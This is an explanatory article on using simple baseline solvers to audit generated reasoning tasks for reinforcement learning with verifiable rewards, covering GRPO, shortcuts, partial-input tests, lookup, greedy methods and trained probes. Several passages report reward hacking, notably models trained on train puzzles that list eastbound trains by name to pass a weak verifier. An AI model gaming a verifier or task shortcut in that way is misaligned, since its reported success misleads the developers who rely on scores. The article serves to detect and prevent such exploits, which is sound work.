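# Heuristic baseline solvers as audits of generated reasoning tasks

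## Generated reasoning tasks and the shortcuts they can contain

A heuristic baseline solver is a simple program that answers puzzles without the reasoning their author intended. It might always give the same answer, or copy a word from the question. These solvers are useful to developers of language models, who now train models on unlimited numbers of puzzles that other programs generate and grade, without anyone reading each one. If a baseline solver scores well on a type of puzzle, a model can score well the same way, and training may push it towards doing so. Auditing a task means running baseline solvers on it and then acting on what they solve.

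### A puzzle and its parts

The open-source Python library Reasoning Gym includes a puzzle about counting legs. If a user requests ten of these problems with the seed 42, the first is to count the legs of a sea slug and a deer (4), the second is to count those of two sheep and two dogs (16), and the third is to count those of a crab, two lobsters, a human, a cow and a bee (42).

The generator is the program that writes these questions. It draws animals and quantities at random, starting from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same ten problems and a new seed gives others. Other settings control the difficulty, such as how many animals a question may contain. An instance is one problem together with the data needed to mark it, which here is the list of animals and the correct total. The verifier is the code that scores an answer against that data, giving 1.0 for a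 correct total. Some tasks, such as solving a Rubik's cube, have many correct solutions, so the verifier has to test whether the proposed solution works.

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 100 such tasks, from algebra and graph problems to sudoku, and names three design principles. Code must be able to check every answer without human judgment, adjustable parameters must control the difficulty, and tasks should have large solution spaces, meaning many possible answers. The paper credits large solution spaces with "mitigating reward hacking", which means making it harder for a model to collect reward in ways the designer did not want.

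That last principle is reasonable, because a blind guess among three possible answers is right a third of the time, while a sudoku grid filled in at random is almost never correct. But the number of possible answers only limits how varied the correct answers can be. A generator with thousands of possible answers may still produce one of them half the time. Some of the library's tasks also have few possible answers. Its puzzle about truth-tellers and liars has two islanders by default, so it has four possible answers. The paper's experiments measure how well models score and how far training on one kind of task helps with another, but they don't test the claim about reward hacking.

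### How the scores become training

These libraries support a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on the later training stages of open language models, introduced it under that name. The policy, the model being trained, receives an instance as its prompt and writes a response. The verifier checks the answer and returns a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. Training then updates the model's weights to make responses like the rewarded ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with other instances.

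The update needs some idea of what score to expect, since a correct answer to a puzzle that the policy always solves is no news. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that second model in favour of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt (64 in that work, 8 in an example configuration from the Reasoning Gym paper), and GRPO compares each with the average of its group. If the rewards in the group are r₁ to r_G, response i gets the advantage

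A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Say two responses out of eight are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct response stands 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below, and the division rescales these gaps without changing their signs. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every response equals the average, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

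*LEEPS* (2026), a paper on choosing prompts for RLVR, calls these zero-variance groups. Some training recipes discard them, such as the variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. This kind of filter depends on how often the policy succeeds, regardless of its method.

The update itself doesn't distinguish reasoning from filler either. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that when reward comes only at the end, every token (word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. Suppose seven responses in a group reason carefully but slip at the end, while the eighth writes a line of nonsense and guesses right. Only the eighth gets a positive advantage, which applies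 to the nonsense as well as the answer. One lucky guess does little harm, because a different kind of guess is likely to be right on the next instance, but it becomes a problem when the same kind keeps being right.

### Shortcuts, and where they come from

A shortcut is a method that earns reward on many instances of a task without the intended reasoning, meaning the class of solution methods that the designer wanted an instance to require. Whether a method is a shortcut therefore depends on what the designer wanted. For example, the rule "count the animals and multiply by four" gets the two sheep and two dogs right but fails on the sea slug and the deer. The rule is a shortcut if the designer wants the policy to recall how many legs each animal has, and it would earn high reward on a generator that favoured farm animals. A designer who only wanted practice at multiplication might not mind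 it.

A model can get reward without doing the intended reasoning if it exploits a pattern in the task instances or a flaw in the verifier, or if it has memorised the answers. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

A task called acre, also in Reasoning Gym, contains an example of a regularity. Certain objects switch on a detector, the prompt lists the results of earlier trials, and the solver has to say whether a new combination of objects will turn the light on, leave it off, or whether the evidence cannot settle the matter. In the instance that Stojanovski and colleagues print in their appendix, the new combination is a single yellow rubber cylinder. The first trial on the list is that same cylinder on its own, with the light on. A program that finds the matching line and copies its result gets full marks with no causal inference at all. The verifier has done its job, and the program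 has stored nothing from earlier instances. (A single printed example gives no idea how many acre instances are like this, which is the sort of thing an audit measures.)

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents a flaw in a verifier. The task shows a model some trains, labelled eastbound or westbound, and asks for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Models trained with RLVR sometimes skipped the rule and listed the eastbound trains by name. The list passes because the verifier only checks whether the output gives these particular trains the right labels. The flaw can be fixed without changing the task instances, by renaming every train and car before testing the rule. A real rule still passes this check, but a list of names fails. The researchers trained two copies of one model, changing only the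 verifier. The copy trained with the original check exploited it increasingly often, while the exploit stayed near zero in the copy trained with the renaming check.

Helff and colleagues use the term "reward shortcut" only for exploits of the verifier, and people commonly think of the problem that narrowly. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one failure mode of RLVR, a solution that passes verification without being correct. This leaves out the yellow cylinder example, where "on" is the correct answer and a perfect verifier should accept it.

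Generated tasks mostly solve the problem of memorised answers, because a policy gains little from storing the answers to a fixed list of questions when each new seed produces new ones. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, call their library of generators immune to benchmark contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. Questions can still repeat. Reasoning Gym's prime factorization task draws a whole number from 2 to 1,000 by default, so it has only 999 different questions. Stojanovski and colleagues' claim that no two generated instances are identical is therefore too strong if taken literally, though it becomes reasonable for most tasks with larger settings.

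New seeds don't remove a regularity, though, because the generator builds it into every batch. Generating more instances only gives the policy more practice at exploiting it. This is the main reason baseline audits target regularities. The other reason is that a baseline solver reads an instance and returns an ordinary answer, so if the verifier is sound, any score above chance must come from the instances. Ordinary answers seldom expose a weak verifier; exposing one usually takes odd output such as the list of trains. For memorised answers, it is simpler to change the seed and see whether the score drops.

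### Single instances and whole distributions

The copied cylinder is a fault in one instance, so a developer could delete that instance, or never generate it, and keep the rest of the task. A skewed answer frequency cannot be traced to any single instance. In a version of the detector task where "on" is correct 60 percent of the time and the other two answers 20 percent each, a program that always answers "on" would collect 60 percent of the reward, even if every instance required careful inference.

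GRPO would reward a drift in that direction. If the policy starts by picking among the three answers at random, about a third of each group is correct whatever the right answer is. Ignoring the rescaling, an "on" response then scores on average 0.27 above its group's mean (0.6 minus 0.33), and an "off" or "undetermined" response scores 0.13 below it, so the update makes "on" more likely. If the policy ended up answering "on" every time, all the responses in a group would get the same score, right or wrong, and every advantage would be zero. The reward would then not change the policy's answer unless sampling produced a different one. Designers of generators know about the skew, and the 2026 version of *Reasoning Core* caps how often any one answer label may appear in a batch.

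A weak solver can get an instance right because the instance is easy or because the solver takes a shortcut. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) describes an equation task from the library's first version that illustrates the difference. The generator starts from a system of equations with a known solution and disguises it by adding multiples of the equations to one another. In some instances it then inserts a contradiction, so that the right answer is "No solution", or removes an equation, so that it is "Multiple solutions". The paper's example gives X1 + 13 = 0 and X3 − 21 = 0, and asks for X2. Since X2 appears in neither equation, it can take any value, and the answer is "Multiple solutions". A very short program could check for this, but it would be using the intended reasoning, since a mathematician would give the same reason. A program that answers "Multiple solutions"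 to everything also gets this instance right, but by a shortcut. Telling the two programs apart requires their scores over many instances, and someone still has to decide what the task was for.

Hard instances can be open to shortcuts too. Solving a system of twenty equations with one removed takes real work, while giving the fixed answer takes no more effort than it does for a smaller system. Models responded to that difference in the train puzzles. Across all the models they tested, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Those shortcuts exploited the verifier, so the counts do not directly measure how often models exploit regularities in the instances, but they are evidence against the idea that making puzzles harder makes them safer.

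### Where the method comes from

Baseline audits are older than RLVR and began with datasets that people had written or labelled. In the 2010s, researchers in visual question answering, where a system answers questions about a picture, tested models that received only the question, and these did far better than they should have. Researchers ran similar tests in language inference, where a system decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone. On SNLI, a large dataset for which crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, it reached 69.0 percent, against 34.3 percent for always giving the most common label, and it beat that baseline on six of ten datasets. It did so partly because of give-away words, which occur mostly under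 one label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a hypothesis-only model. For generated puzzles, the most informative of the ten datasets are two that programs had assembled from older annotations with little human involvement. On one, which tests which noun a pronoun refers to, the classifier did no better than the most common label. On the other, which programs had built from general templates, it scored 86.6 percent against 65.4 and beat the best published system that read both sentences.

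## Hand-written baselines: fixed guesses, surface rules, lookup and greedy methods

Poliak and colleagues needed a trained classifier to pick up the give-away words in their datasets. Many of the regularities that reveal answers in generated puzzles are easier to find. A developer who suspects such a regularity can write a rule of a few lines, run it on ten thousand new instances and compare its score with the chance rate, the share of instances it would get right by luck. Each rule tests for one suspected regularity.

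### The most frequent answer

The simplest baseline ignores the prompt and always returns the most common correct answer in a batch of instances. Its score is that answer's share, such as the 60 percent for "on" in the skewed detector task.

A single count of answers over the whole task can hide a skew. Suppose 90 percent of the answers are "yes" at an easy setting with small puzzles, and 90 percent are "no" at a hard setting with large ones. Always answering "yes" scores only 50 percent on an even mixture of the two. But a policy can usually distinguish small puzzles from large ones, and it can score 90 percent by answering "yes" to the small ones and "no" to the large ones. So the developer has to repeat the count at each difficulty setting.

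*Geometric Parrots* (2026) tests how models that take images reason about space and physics, using questions in a fixed order that are meant to get harder. Always guessing the most common answer is correct 27.5 percent of the time on the fourth question and 41.4 percent on the fifth, which is a what-if version of the fourth with fewer distinct answers. Every model had higher raw accuracy on the fifth question than on the fourth, and the intended order appeared only after the researchers corrected the scores for this baseline.

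A fixed guess on a multiple-choice task can always choose the same letter or always choose the same answer text. Shuffling the options stops the letter baseline from exploiting uneven placement of the correct answers, but it doesn't affect the text baseline. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which tests a language model tuned for questions about longevity, runs both baselines. On one of its tasks, the best fixed letter was right 51.1 percent of the time and the best fixed text 82.3 percent.

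The paper also picks the constant on one part of the data and scores it on another, because a constant's score is inflated on the batch used to select it. On one task, the constant scored 27.0 percent on the part used to select it and 25.5 percent on the other. The inflation is larger when there are many possible answers. If a task has 100 equally likely answers and the developer looks at 100 instances, the most common answer will usually appear four or five times, although no constant can score more than 1 percent in the long run. With a generator, the developer can easily correct for this by using a new seed to create a new batch for scoring.

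Balancing the answers rules out only the shortcut of always guessing the most common one. If "on", "off" and "undetermined" were equally common in the detector task, a program could still copy the result of a matching trial.

### Rules on length, position and counts

Surface rules are slightly less crude than fixed guesses. They use features such as the prompt's length, the position of an item or the number of times something occurs, without following what the prompt means. They tend to work when a generator builds instances differently for each answer. For example, the task might be to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. If the generator makes each "yes" instance by drawing a random network and then adding a path, the "yes" networks will have more links on average. The rule "answer yes if there are more than twelve links" will then beat chance without tracing any path.

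Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, checked their own generators for this. Their puzzles use Petri nets, diagrams in which "places" hold tokens and "transitions" fire, taking tokens from some places and adding them to others. A typical question is whether the net can reach a deadlock, a state in which no transition can fire. The generators build most of the nets around a structure that determines the answer, then add parts that don't change it, so "yes" nets and "no" nets may differ in size.

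The researchers counted surface features of the prompt, such as places, transitions, arcs, tokens and empty places. They fitted a linear model to these counts for each type of question and compared it with a trivial baseline. This is a step towards the learned classifiers in the next section. The largest gain over the baseline was 4.00 points, on whether a given transition can ever fire. The linear model scored 4.83 points below the baseline on deadlocks, and 0.08 and 1.08 points above it on the two tasks with whole-number answers.

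These numbers are reassuring but not quite conclusive. The benchmark has 600 questions of each yes-or-no type, half with each answer, so a 50 percent score has a standard error of about two points. A gain of four points could be luck or a weak regularity, and generating a few thousand more instances could settle which. The counts also leave out how the arcs connect the parts, so two nets with identical counts can have opposite answers, and the counts would not reveal a clue to the answer in those connections.

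Position rules can expose a fault in the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which the task is to identify the step that caused an AI agent's failure. These benchmarks use recorded runs rather than generated puzzles, but a position rule still applies, such as always naming the last step. In one benchmark, τ-bench, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1 percent of the failures. In the others, the correct answer was set by convention, usually as the point where the agent gave up, and naming the last step was nearly always right. When the researchers kept only the failures with a confirmed step, the answers moved towards the middle of the runs and the accuracy of the position rules fell to near random.

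The same study includes 2,221 worked solutions from another benchmark, ProcessBench. Its labels mark the first wrong step, so they fall early, and a baseline that always guesses the last step would get none of them right. A position baseline should therefore try the beginning, the end and a few places in between.

### Hiding part of the prompt

A partial-input baseline tries to answer with part of the prompt hidden. If it succeeds, the hidden part was unnecessary. The developer chooses what to hide, but the solver is often a trained model.

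In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran this test on bAbI, a set of 20 generated reading tasks. Each instance is a short passage followed by a question. In a typical passage, several people move between rooms, and the question is where one of them is. A program generated the text from templates, using a vocabulary of only 150 words.

The researchers trained a memory network, a type of neural network common at the time, on three versions of each task. One was intact. For the passage-only version they kept each passage with its correct answer but attached a random question. For the question-only version they scrambled the passage instead. The passage-only model scored above 50 percent on 14 of the 20 tasks. Some of the results, in percent, were:

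| bAbI task | Full prompt | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one supporting fact | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 2: two supporting facts | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 6: yes-or-no questions | 100 | 50 | 48 |
| 7: counting | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| 13: who "they" refers to | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| 18: comparing sizes | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| 20: people's motives | 100 | 70 | 100 |

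On task 13, the model did as well with an irrelevant question as with the right one, so the correct room must have been clear from the passage alone. Task 18 asks whether one object fits inside another, and a model can learn to answer without the passage if the objects keep the same sizes from story to story.

Fifty percent is a poor threshold, however, because chance differs by task. On the yes-or-no task, both partial models scored near chance. On task 1, where the answer is one of six rooms, 53 percent is far above chance and the question-only score of 18 percent is close to it. Kaushik and Lipton don't list the score from always giving the most frequent answer, which would have helped in interpreting the counting task. That task's questions contain little beyond a person's name, so the question-only score of 48 percent probably reflects one very common answer, and the passage adds the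 other 37 points.

The full-prompt score is not always a useful comparison either. On task 3, the passage-only model beat the full model by 21 points only because the full model had failed to learn the task.

One can also hide only part of the input. In the Children's Book Test, each question comes with 20 sentences of story, and Kaushik and Lipton gave a model only the last one. Compared with using the whole passage, its accuracy fell from 48.8 to 45.0 percent on missing verbs and rose from 34.1 to 37.9 percent on missing prepositions. For a generated puzzle, one can similarly keep only the line that shares the most words with the question, which would catch the copied yellow cylinder. If a task offers several options, one can hide everything except the options. This test exposed a flaw in the RAVEN picture puzzles.

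Kaushik and Lipton suspected that datasets assembled by programs were especially prone to these weaknesses, because a dataset can go into wide use before anyone has spent many hours reading it. They were writing about fill-in-the-blank questions, but people read even less of the output of a generator that never produces the same batch twice.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of partial-input tests, points out that a good score on one doesn't identify the cue. A developer who learns that the passage gives away the answer still has to find out how. The score also doesn't show that a model given the whole prompt relies on the cue, a caution that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tests for this reliance by changing part of the input and checking whether the model's answer changes.

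### Lookup among earlier instances

A lookup baseline stores earlier instances and their answers. Given a new instance, it finds the most similar stored one and copies its answer. This works if instances repeat, or if the differences between them don't affect the answer.

Exact lookup would work well on Reasoning Gym's prime factorization task because it has only 999 possible questions. If the generator draws numbers uniformly, 2,000 instances will cover about 86 percent of the questions and 5,000 will cover over 99 percent. Approximate lookup by nearest number would fail completely, because neighbouring numbers have unrelated factors (210 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, and 211 is prime). The measure of similarity has to suit the task, so a bad score may only mean that the developer chose the wrong measure.

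The test is still needed after duplicates are removed. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on puzzle games such as Rush Hour, in which the player slides cars out of the way to free a red one. It discards a puzzle if its hash, a short code computed from the starting board, matches that of another puzzle. This catches exact repeats but misses a board that has the same solution as another and differs only by an extra car in a corner, where it blocks nothing.

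*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) reports a memorisation baseline for generated physics puzzles. The player places a ball in a two-dimensional scene so that, once objects fall under gravity, a goal is met, such as a green ball touching a blue wall. The generator has 25 templates for the one-ball puzzles and makes 100 variants of each. The baseline takes 10,000 random placements and records what share of the training puzzles each one solves. It then tries them on new puzzles from highest share to lowest, regardless of the scene.

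The score runs from 0 to 100 over up to 100 attempts. Attempt k has weight log(k + 1) − log(k), so the first ten attempts count for about half. On puzzles from unfamiliar templates, the memorised list scored 18.5 and random placement scored 13.0. The list was ahead in all ten data splits, so some placements work across many kinds of puzzle. With two balls to place, the scores fell to 3.7 and 2.6.

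On familiar templates, the baseline scored 2.4, against 13.7 for random placement. This is odd, because the baseline was given each puzzle's template and kept a separate list for each template. A placement that solves many variants of a puzzle should solve a new variant at least as often as an arbitrary placement does. Bakhtin and colleagues don't explain the result, and an error in the baseline seems at least as likely as some property of the puzzles, so the 2.4 isn't proof that memorising doesn't work on these templates.

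In the same paper, the researchers checked more directly for "master solutions" by sampling a million placements and counting how many of a template's 100 puzzles each one solved. A placement that solved nearly all of them would show that the variants barely differed. The two-ball puzzles generally required more varied solutions than the one-ball puzzles. This check needs no measure of similarity and can be used for any task whose verifier accepts many different solutions.

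Lookup fails when the answer changes with every instance, even if a trivial rule produces it. For example, a lookup table of any size would fail on a task whose rule is "copy the third word of the prompt."

### Greedy methods

A greedy method builds its answer one step at a time, choosing whatever looks best at that moment and never revising an earlier choice. Designers often intend planning or optimisation puzzles to require more than this, so a greedy solver is a natural baseline for such puzzles.

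A task might ask for the fewest coins that add up to a target, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. The greedy rule takes the largest coin that still fits. For 6 it takes 4, 1 and 1, although two 3s are enough. For 10 it takes 4, 4, 1 and 1, although 4, 3 and 3 are enough. It finds the minimum for the other ten targets from 1 to 12, so a policy that had learned only this rule would earn 83 percent of the reward.

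How often greedy fails depends on the coin values. Here it fails on every fourth target from 6 upwards (6, 10, 14 and so on), so it succeeds on 76 percent of targets up to 100. With American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, it never fails. A generator that picks new coin values for each instance will mix coin sets where greedy always works with sets where it sometimes fails.

GRPO would not correct a policy that always followed the rule, because its responses to any given target would be all correct or all incorrect. The policy would improve only if it sometimes departed from the rule on a target where the rule fails.

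Coin answers are right or wrong, but many optimisation tasks give partial credit for a solution that is nearly as good as the best. The useful number is then how far greedy falls short. Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, grade their instances by it. In their task a solver selects items that have individual values and also add or subtract value in pairs, subject to rules about which items may go together. The researchers generated instances in which the pair effects outweigh the individual values, to mislead greedy methods. They define the gap as

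gap = (V − max(0, S)) / V

where S is the score of the method and V is the best valid score that any of the compared methods reached on that instance. An instance is trivial if greedy's gap is below 1 percent, moderate from 1 to 10 percent, and hard at 10 percent or more.

The greedy method's average gap was 22.8 percent, and its median gap on the hard instances was above 30 percent. The starting language model, which writes a program to solve the problem, did worse, with a gap of 28.7 percent even when the best of 64 programs was kept. After training with GRPO, the model's gap was 5.0 percent. The reward penalized programs that merely sorted the items by weight, so the researchers evidently expected the model to drift towards greedy methods.

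The grades depend on the best solver in the comparison, because V may not be the true optimum. If greedy scores 95 and the best known solution scores 100, the gap is 5 percent and the instance counts as moderate. If an undiscovered solution scores 110, the real gap is 13.6 percent and the instance is hard. A weak set of solvers therefore makes the task look easier for greedy methods than it is.

### Which random knapsacks are hard

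Massoudi and colleagues designed their instances to defeat greedy methods. A generator that draws random numbers may produce much easier ones. In the knapsack problem, for example, how well a greedy method does depends heavily on the numbers drawn. Each item has a weight and a profit, and the solver must choose the most profitable selection that fits within a weight limit. The greedy method takes items in order of profit per unit of weight. With a limit of 10, it takes an item of weight 6 and profit 7 over two items of weight 5 and profit 5 each, for a total profit of 7 when 10 was possible.

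Pisinger (2005), in *Where are the hard knapsack problems?*, measured how long exact solvers took on different kinds of random instance. Instances with independently drawn weights and profits, the simplest kind to generate, are generally easy because the items vary so much that a solver can quickly rule many of them in or out. Instances become hard when each item's profit is its weight plus a fixed amount. The best solution with whole items then falls well short of what fractions of items would allow, so the usual upper bounds help little. Ranking the items by profit per unit of weight also becomes the same as ranking them by weight, so the borderline items all weigh about the same, which makes the remaining space difficult to fill exactly.

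Pisinger also built new classes of hard instances with small numbers. In one class, every item is a multiple of one of two base items. How hard these instances were depended on the solver. With 100 items, Expknap, which searches through a tree of choices, could not finish the test set within its limits, while Minknap, which builds up solutions in a table, needed 0.2 milliseconds on average. Smith-Miles, Christiansen and Muñoz (2020) later returned to Pisinger's question, noting that the structure of the classical test instances had limited their difficulty.

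These running times are for exact solvers and don't measure how well greedy does, but a bound in Pisinger's paper limits how far greedy can fall below the optimum. Suppose greedy stops at the first item that doesn't fit. Filling the remaining space with a fraction of that item would bring the total to at least the best that whole items can reach, so greedy loses less than the profit of one item. With 1,000 items, weights up to 1,000 and a limit of half the total weight, greedy collects roughly 400,000 when profits are independent of weight and 320,000 when profit is weight plus 100. No item is worth more than 1,100, so the gap is under half a percent in both cases.

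Under Massoudi and colleagues' grading, both kinds of knapsack would therefore be trivial, including the kind that exact solvers struggle with. A developer who gives partial credit should worry that greedy can score well on large knapsacks of either kind. If the verifier accepts only the exact optimum, a greedy answer half a percent short earns nothing, and the developer needs to count how often greedy finds the optimum.

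### One-step deduction

Logic puzzles have their own greedy methods. In sudoku, the solver fills any cell that has only one possible digit and repeats until no such cell remains. In Minesweeper, where numbers on a grid show how many neighbouring squares hide mines, the solver considers one number at a time. If a 2 has exactly two hidden neighbours, both are mines. If the solver has already found both mines next to a 2, the other neighbours are safe.

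Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, use rules of this kind to reward a model for each good move. Their sudoku rule picks a forced cell, meaning one with only one possible digit, if there is one, and otherwise picks the cell with the fewest possible digits. The rule also has access to the solution, so it never enters a wrong digit. A baseline wouldn't have the solution, so it should stop or guess when no forced cells remain. Their puzzles leave 40 of the 81 cells blank, and filling forced cells is probably enough to solve many of them, which would be easy to check.

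Their Minesweeper rule goes beyond one-step deduction by considering every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers. It opens squares that are safe in every arrangement and, if no such square exists, takes the least risky guess. On five-by-five boards with five mines, it won 78.6 percent of games. Logic alone can't win some boards, and Wang and colleagues likewise leave boards in their training set that may require a guess. A one-step baseline that won 60 percent of these games would leave little room for deeper reasoning to improve the result, because even this much more thorough method wins fewer than four in five.

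One-step deduction is still reasoning, so it counts as a shortcut only if the designer wanted longer chains of inference.

### When greedy is the correct algorithm

Sometimes a greedy method is the solution the task designer intended. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) train models on activity scheduling. The prompt lists activities with start and end times, and the solver must choose as many as possible without overlaps. The textbook greedy method repeatedly takes the activity that finishes earliest and discards everything that overlaps with it.

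Repeatedly choosing the compatible activity that finishes earliest always gives the largest possible number of activities. Replacing the first activity in any optimal schedule with the one that finishes earliest overall keeps the number of activities the same and creates no overlap, because the replacement ends no later. Repeating this argument for the remaining time turns the optimal schedule into the greedy one. Alam and Rastogi also build every instance so that the greedy answer is the only optimum. A greedy baseline would score 100 percent on their task, but this wouldn't reveal a shortcut, because the greedy method solves the problem correctly.

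The argument above works only because every activity counts the same, so a small change to the task would break it. If activities had different values, one worth 10 might overlap with two short ones worth 1 each, and choosing by finish time would pick the short ones.

Other greedy rules are shortcuts even in the original task. One of the printed examples has five activities, sorted here by finish time:

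| Activity | Length in minutes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86 | 04:48 to 06:14 |
| 1 | 75 | 06:09 to 07:24 |
| 2 | 70 | 07:13 to 08:23 |
| 3 | 119 | 07:29 to 09:28 |
| 4 | 114 | 08:24 to 10:18 |

Choosing activities by earliest finish, earliest start or shortest duration gives activities 5, 2 and 4 in each case. The last two rules are not correct in general, because a long activity that starts first can block all the others, and a short one can overlap two longer ones that don't overlap each other. To find out how often these two rules fail, a developer has to run all three on many instances and look at those where the results differ.

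A policy that scores well on such a task may not be running the correct algorithm either. The models that Alam and Rastogi trained often began with a list of activities meant to be sorted by finish time, as the algorithm requires. When the reward depended on choosing the right activities, the most common answer among 256 responses was right for over 70 percent of the test instances, but the list was in the right order only about 2 percent of the time, so the right schedules did not come from the list.

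### What a failed baseline leaves open

A task may contain a trivial pattern even if all these baselines do badly. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) make this point in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. When a baseline that sees only one part of the input fails, that rules out one kind of pattern in that part, but a trivial pattern may still run across both parts.

They demonstrate this with language inference, the task that Poliak and colleagues studied. They added a code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the pair gave away the label:

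| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so seeing only the A or only the B gives no information about the answer. Anyone who sees both can look up the answer in the table without understanding either sentence. No model restricted to one sentence can detect this shortcut.

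Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in real data, the SNLI dataset. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1 percent. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6 percent, a gain equal to 15 percent of the first version's errors. In one case the added noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because people near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

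The code words prove the logical point without the SNLI result. The 15 percent on SNLI is weaker evidence. Feng and colleagues treat the noun as useless to a human reader, but it gives some information about the premise, and part of the gain may come from using that information sensibly. The full-prompt classifier scored 88.3 percent, so adding more of the premise was bound to help.

A similar case in reading comprehension is Who-did-What, a dataset of news stories with a missing name. It leaves out some questions so that simple rules, such as picking the name that appears first or most often, score poorly. Kaushik and Lipton's passage-only model still scored 52.2 percent, with an average of 3.5 names to choose from, while the full model scored 67.0 percent. After such filtering, the original rules are expected to fail, and their failure is little evidence about how other rules would do.

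Generated puzzles can hide patterns of the same type. For example, a generator might build networks in two separate halves, with odd-numbered points in one and even-numbered points in the other, so that there is always a path from 7 to 15 but never one from 7 to 12. A rule that uses only the starting point, only the end point or only the number of links does no better than chance, but checking whether the two numbers are both odd or both even gives the right answer every time. Koussios and colleagues guard against such artefacts by shuffling the names of the places and transitions before writing out each net.

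Feng and colleagues describe baselines as hypothesis tests and say that nobody can list every way a model might cheat. This is less of a problem for generated tasks than for their crowdsourced sentences, because the developer has the generator's source code. Every random choice in the code could be the basis for a rule, as could every point where the code treats one answer differently from another. A developer reading the network generator would notice the odd and even numbers much sooner than someone reading its puzzles.

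Sample size is also less of an obstacle. A shortcut that solves 5 percent of the instances in a balanced yes-or-no task adds only 2.5 points to a baseline that otherwise guesses, because guessing would already get half of those instances right. The standard error is 3.5 points on 200 instances, too large to detect that gain reliably, but on 20,000 it falls to about 0.35 points and the gain would be obvious. A report of a null result should therefore state the rule tested and the number of instances used. A developer can also plant a known regularity in a copy of the generator, as Feng and colleagues did with their code words, and check whether any of the baselines detects it.

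## Trained probes and language models that answer without reasoning

A hand-written rule only tests a regularity that somebody already suspects. For the networks split into odd and even halves, the developer has to think of comparing the two numbers before writing that rule. A probe is a baseline solver that learns its own rule. The developer trains it on some instances and their correct answers, then scores it on others.

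A language model can also serve as a baseline solver if the developer makes it answer without written reasoning. AI companies now filter training questions this way. Using a language model takes less work than writing rules or training probes, but the model's correct answers are harder to interpret.

### How a probe finds a pattern

One common probe is the random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree sorts instances with a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as "are there more than twelve links?" or "is the starting point odd?" The training algorithm picks the questions that best separate the answers. The developer can therefore supply thirty features without knowing which of them matter, or whether two matter only in combination. In the odd-and-even networks, a tree that asks about the starting point and then about the end point separates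 the answers perfectly. (Trees choose one question at a time, so many of them will miss such a pair, which is one reason to grow a lot of trees.)

The developer still has to choose the features. A forest that received only the number of links and the prompt length would never find the odd-and-even pattern. A fine-tuned language model takes the prompt itself as input and needs no list of features, but it is harder to tell what the model has learned.

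### Cross-validation

A flexible probe can memorise its training instances. If the trees grow deep enough, a forest will get nearly all of them right even when a coin flip decided every answer. Only its score on other instances means anything, and cross-validation is a way of getting such a score for every instance in a dataset. With 1,000 instances and five folds, it works like this:

1. Shuffle the instances and split them into five folds of 200.
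2. Train a probe on four of the folds, which is 800 instances.
3. Have it answer the 200 instances in the held-out fold, and record how it does on each.
4. Start again with an untrained probe and a different held-out fold, until all five folds have had their turn.

The average over all 1,000 instances estimates how much of the task the probe can answer from patterns alone. Each instance also gets a bias score, which measures how reliably probes that were not trained on it answer it correctly. Developers can use this score to decide which instances to remove.

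A developer with a generator can instead train the probe on one batch and score it on a batch from a new seed. This is simpler, and it does not detect patterns that occur by chance in only one batch. Those patterns matter in a fixed dataset but hardly matter if training keeps drawing new instances.

The probe's training and test folds have to be properly separate. If a generator produces five questions about each network, a random split will put questions about the same network in both folds, and the probe can do well by recognising the network. Keeping all five questions in one fold prevents this.

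The score should also be compared with the baseline of always giving the most common training answer, which can score below 50 percent on a balanced task. If exactly 500 answers are "yes" and 500 are "no", a held-out fold with a few extra "yes" answers leaves more "no" answers in the training folds, so the baseline guesses "no" and is wrong more than half the time. It scores about 47.5 percent on average, and a probe that scores 48 percent on this task has probably just learned which training answer was more common.

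### The Test-set Stress-Test

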